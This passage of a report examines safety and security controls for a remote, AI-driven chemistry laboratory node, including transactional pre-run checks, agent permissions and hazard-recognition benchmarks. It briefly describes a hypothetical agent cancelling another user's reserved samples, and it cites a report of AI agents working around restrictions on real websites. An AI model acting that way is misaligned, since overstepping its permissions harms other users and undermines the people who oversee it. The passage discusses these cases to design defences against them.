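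False alarms take little time to review at this scale. Suppose the node receives 1,000 requests a year, one of them harmful, and the software wrongly flags 2% of the rest. A chemist would have about 20 legitimate requests to review, which would take ten hours a year at half an hour each. The greater danger is that a reviewer who sees only false alarms for years starts approving flagged requests out of habit.

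A language model that translates requests into robot instructions might also refuse harmful ones, but the node's operators shouldn't rely on it to do so. In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have done little to test how well models resist misuse involving advanced science. Earlier tests mostly used requests that needed little expertise or carried little risk.

### Unsafe and unauthorised instructions

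An agent might tell the robot to heat a capped vial to 120 °C when the solvent boils at 65 °C. The command is correctly formatted and the heater can reach that temperature, so the machine raises no error. *Safe-SDL* calls this problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

Its remedy is to treat each operation like a bank transfer, which either goes through completely or leaves the account unchanged. The system logs the agent's request and reserves the equipment so that no other program can use it. It then simulates the operation, including the intermediate steps, and compares the result with the safety limits. The machines start only after this check. Sensors check that the real outcome matches the plan, and the system aborts if it doesn't.

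Chemical reactions are hard to undo, so most of the protection has to come from checks before the run. A simulation can easily predict whether a vial will overflow, but it may not give a good estimate of how much heat an untried reaction will release, and the node exists partly to run such reactions.

An agent can also send a safe instruction that it is not authorized to send. For example, if another user has reserved the LC-MS, an agent might cancel that user's samples to save time. The best control is to deny the agent's account permission to cancel other people's work or change its own limits. Ordinary software can enforce these limits, as it did in the Toronto experiment.

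Such permissions will matter most at nodes that invite agents as users. The University of Utah's *U Selected for Elite National Network of AI-driven ‘Cloud Laboratories’* (2026) describes its node, AURORA, as a place where "scientists and AI agents anywhere in the country" can design and run experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, and the report is evidence about how agents respond to obstacles rather than about laboratories.

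AURORA will test new instruments and control software at a companion facility in Arkansas before using them in its main laboratory. This should catch many faults in Utah's own software. It gives less protection against a visiting agent, which can send an unfamiliar instruction at any time and may behave differently after its developer updates the model. Each agent should therefore have its own account, a spending limit and a named person responsible for it.

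Requiring a person to approve each plan is a further safeguard, but it somewhat reduces the laboratory's autonomy. *Safe-SDL* suggests relaxing this requirement gradually, typically after hundreds of operations without an incident. Such a record can rule out common faults, but it is weak evidence about rare events such as an explosion. If 1% of runs caused an incident, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 runs (0.99³⁰⁰). At 250 plates a year, that rate would mean two or three incidents annually.

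### How well language models recognise hazards

Language models can often answer multiple-choice safety questions correctly and still overlook hazards in realistic situations. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at about 87%. When the models had to list the hazards in described laboratory scenes themselves, none scored above 70%, and chemistry was one of the weaker subjects. On average, the models covered 70% of the most common hazards but only 53% of the problems caused by improper operation.

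GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored highest at listing hazards, with 68%. It wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the expected answers. When every model had to list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o did better. A safety agent that lists everything could score well on such a test and still make the one important warning hard to find.

These models are now old, but a newer test, *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. It used 164 tasks photographed by a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. In the more dangerous scenes, trained people judged the level of risk correctly 94.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model listed, and 67.1% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's o3 had the highest multiple-choice score of the models, 78.5%, but judged the level of risk correctly in only 54.3% of the more dangerous scenes.

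All of these three models' errors in the dangerous scenes were underestimates, partly because a model can't overestimate a risk already at the top of the scale. Underestimates are still the worse kind of error for a laboratory, since a false alarm only wastes time. The models also gave too little weight to transparent glassware, which would be a serious weakness in a laboratory full of vials. The node's robots handle vials in fixed positions, so they depend less on vision than the robot in this test. Current models may also do better, but progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee it, since GPT-5.2 scored lower than the much older GPT-4o.

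*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on 60 scenarios. The models almost always noticed when a single sensor reading exceeded its limit, scoring at least 0.975 out of 1. But they consistently gave no early warning when several readings rose together while each stayed below its limit.

Simple code can detect when readings that are each within their limits may be unsafe together. If temperature, pressure and gas concentration are each at 90% of their limits, a program can divide each reading by its limit, add the results to get 2.7, and raise an alarm because the total is above a threshold of 2.4. Chemists would have to choose the threshold, but the program would apply it consistently. Language models are more useful as an extra check, for example to flag an unusual combination of ingredients, provided they cannot override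 the fixed limits.

### What NSF requires

NSF told applicants to explain how they would vet users, their scientific problems and their experiments. Applicants also had to describe their access controls and any problems they expected with research security, which means protecting the work from theft, misuse and improper foreign influence. Every node must have procedures for secure access and for monitoring use of the network. NSF also expects nodes to propose pilot projects that analyse failures and assess the node's safety and security.

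Each team decides the details of how to meet these duties. The solicitation sets no temperature limits, doesn't specify who must approve a run and doesn't mention screening for chemical weapons or controlled drugs. Its most specific safety rule, which concerns biology, requires nodes to follow federal policy on dual-use research (research that could also help someone cause harm) and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

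The government has since replaced that policy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved a new one on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. The administration released it on 28 July, six days after NSF announced the 20 teams. The solicitation still cites the old policy. Scripps hasn't published the terms of its award, so it is unclear whether they name the new one.

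The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent such as a virus more dangerous. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy is based on the possible consequences of the research, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Neither approach would affect a screen of palladium catalysts.

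The policy's other rules may apply to some of the node's users. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes extra review and reporting for all life sciences research, and the definition quoted on University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* includes pharmaceutical research. Someone using the node to make a drug candidate could therefore have more paperwork. A project purely about catalysts probably falls outside the definition, which centres on living organisms, viruses and their products. The policy also restricts life sciences research by "foreign entities of concern", so the node would have to check for them if it admitted users from abroad.

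The policy does little about AI so far. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor AI in biology, but the policy doesn't call for a ban on using it in hazardous projects. Stopping a user who wants to make a chemical weapon or an illegal drug depends on the node's own screening and on other laws, which bind Scripps regardless of the solicitation's terms.

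### Easy access and careful vetting

NSF wants the network to be as easy to use as cloud computing, and it also wants nodes to prevent inappropriate use. These aims hardly conflict in the first years, because the node will probably have few enough new users for its staff to interview each of them.

The conflict will grow if the node starts to accept ideas from anyone in the world, as Orzolek hopes. Staff could then let users run familiar reactions with approved ingredients immediately, and have a chemist review only unusual requests. But the most original experiments would wait longest, even though the laboratory exists partly to find new reactions.

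Vetting could also favour large universities. A two-year college may have no research-security office to vouch for its chemists, and a node that relied on such offices would turn away some of the people NSF most wants to reach. Scripps could vet these users itself, but that would take more staff time per user.

### Supervising one laboratory or many

A central laboratory should be easier to supervise than hundreds of small machines because it has one staff, one store of chemicals and one set of logs. Scripps and NSF cannot see what a group does with a RoboChem-Flex in its own laboratory.

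In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues (2025) conclude that it isn't yet clear whether a central facility or a small laboratory is better suited to the rules on hazardous materials. The co-authors include Abolhasani, who leads the SPEED node. They suggest that a central facility may find it easier to get certified but will need more certificates, or stricter ones, because it does more kinds of work. A small laboratory needs only the certificates for its own experiments but may struggle to afford the protective equipment they require.

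The central laboratory has an advantage over a small group in preventing misuse, as long as its staff check requests. It also has more to protect, because it offers remote users chemicals, equipment and skills they may not have at home. A small group has an advantage in dealing with accidents, because the people who designed the reaction are usually close enough to smell a leak, which remote users can't do, and know how the reaction normally looks.

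The network could make up for some of that lost experience by sharing reports of failures. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) urges the field to prepare for accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophes. If a vial overheats in Raleigh without breaking, Scripps could lower its own concentration limit before running the same reaction. NSF already requires the nodes to share operating data, so they would mainly need to agree on what counts as a near miss and who must report it.
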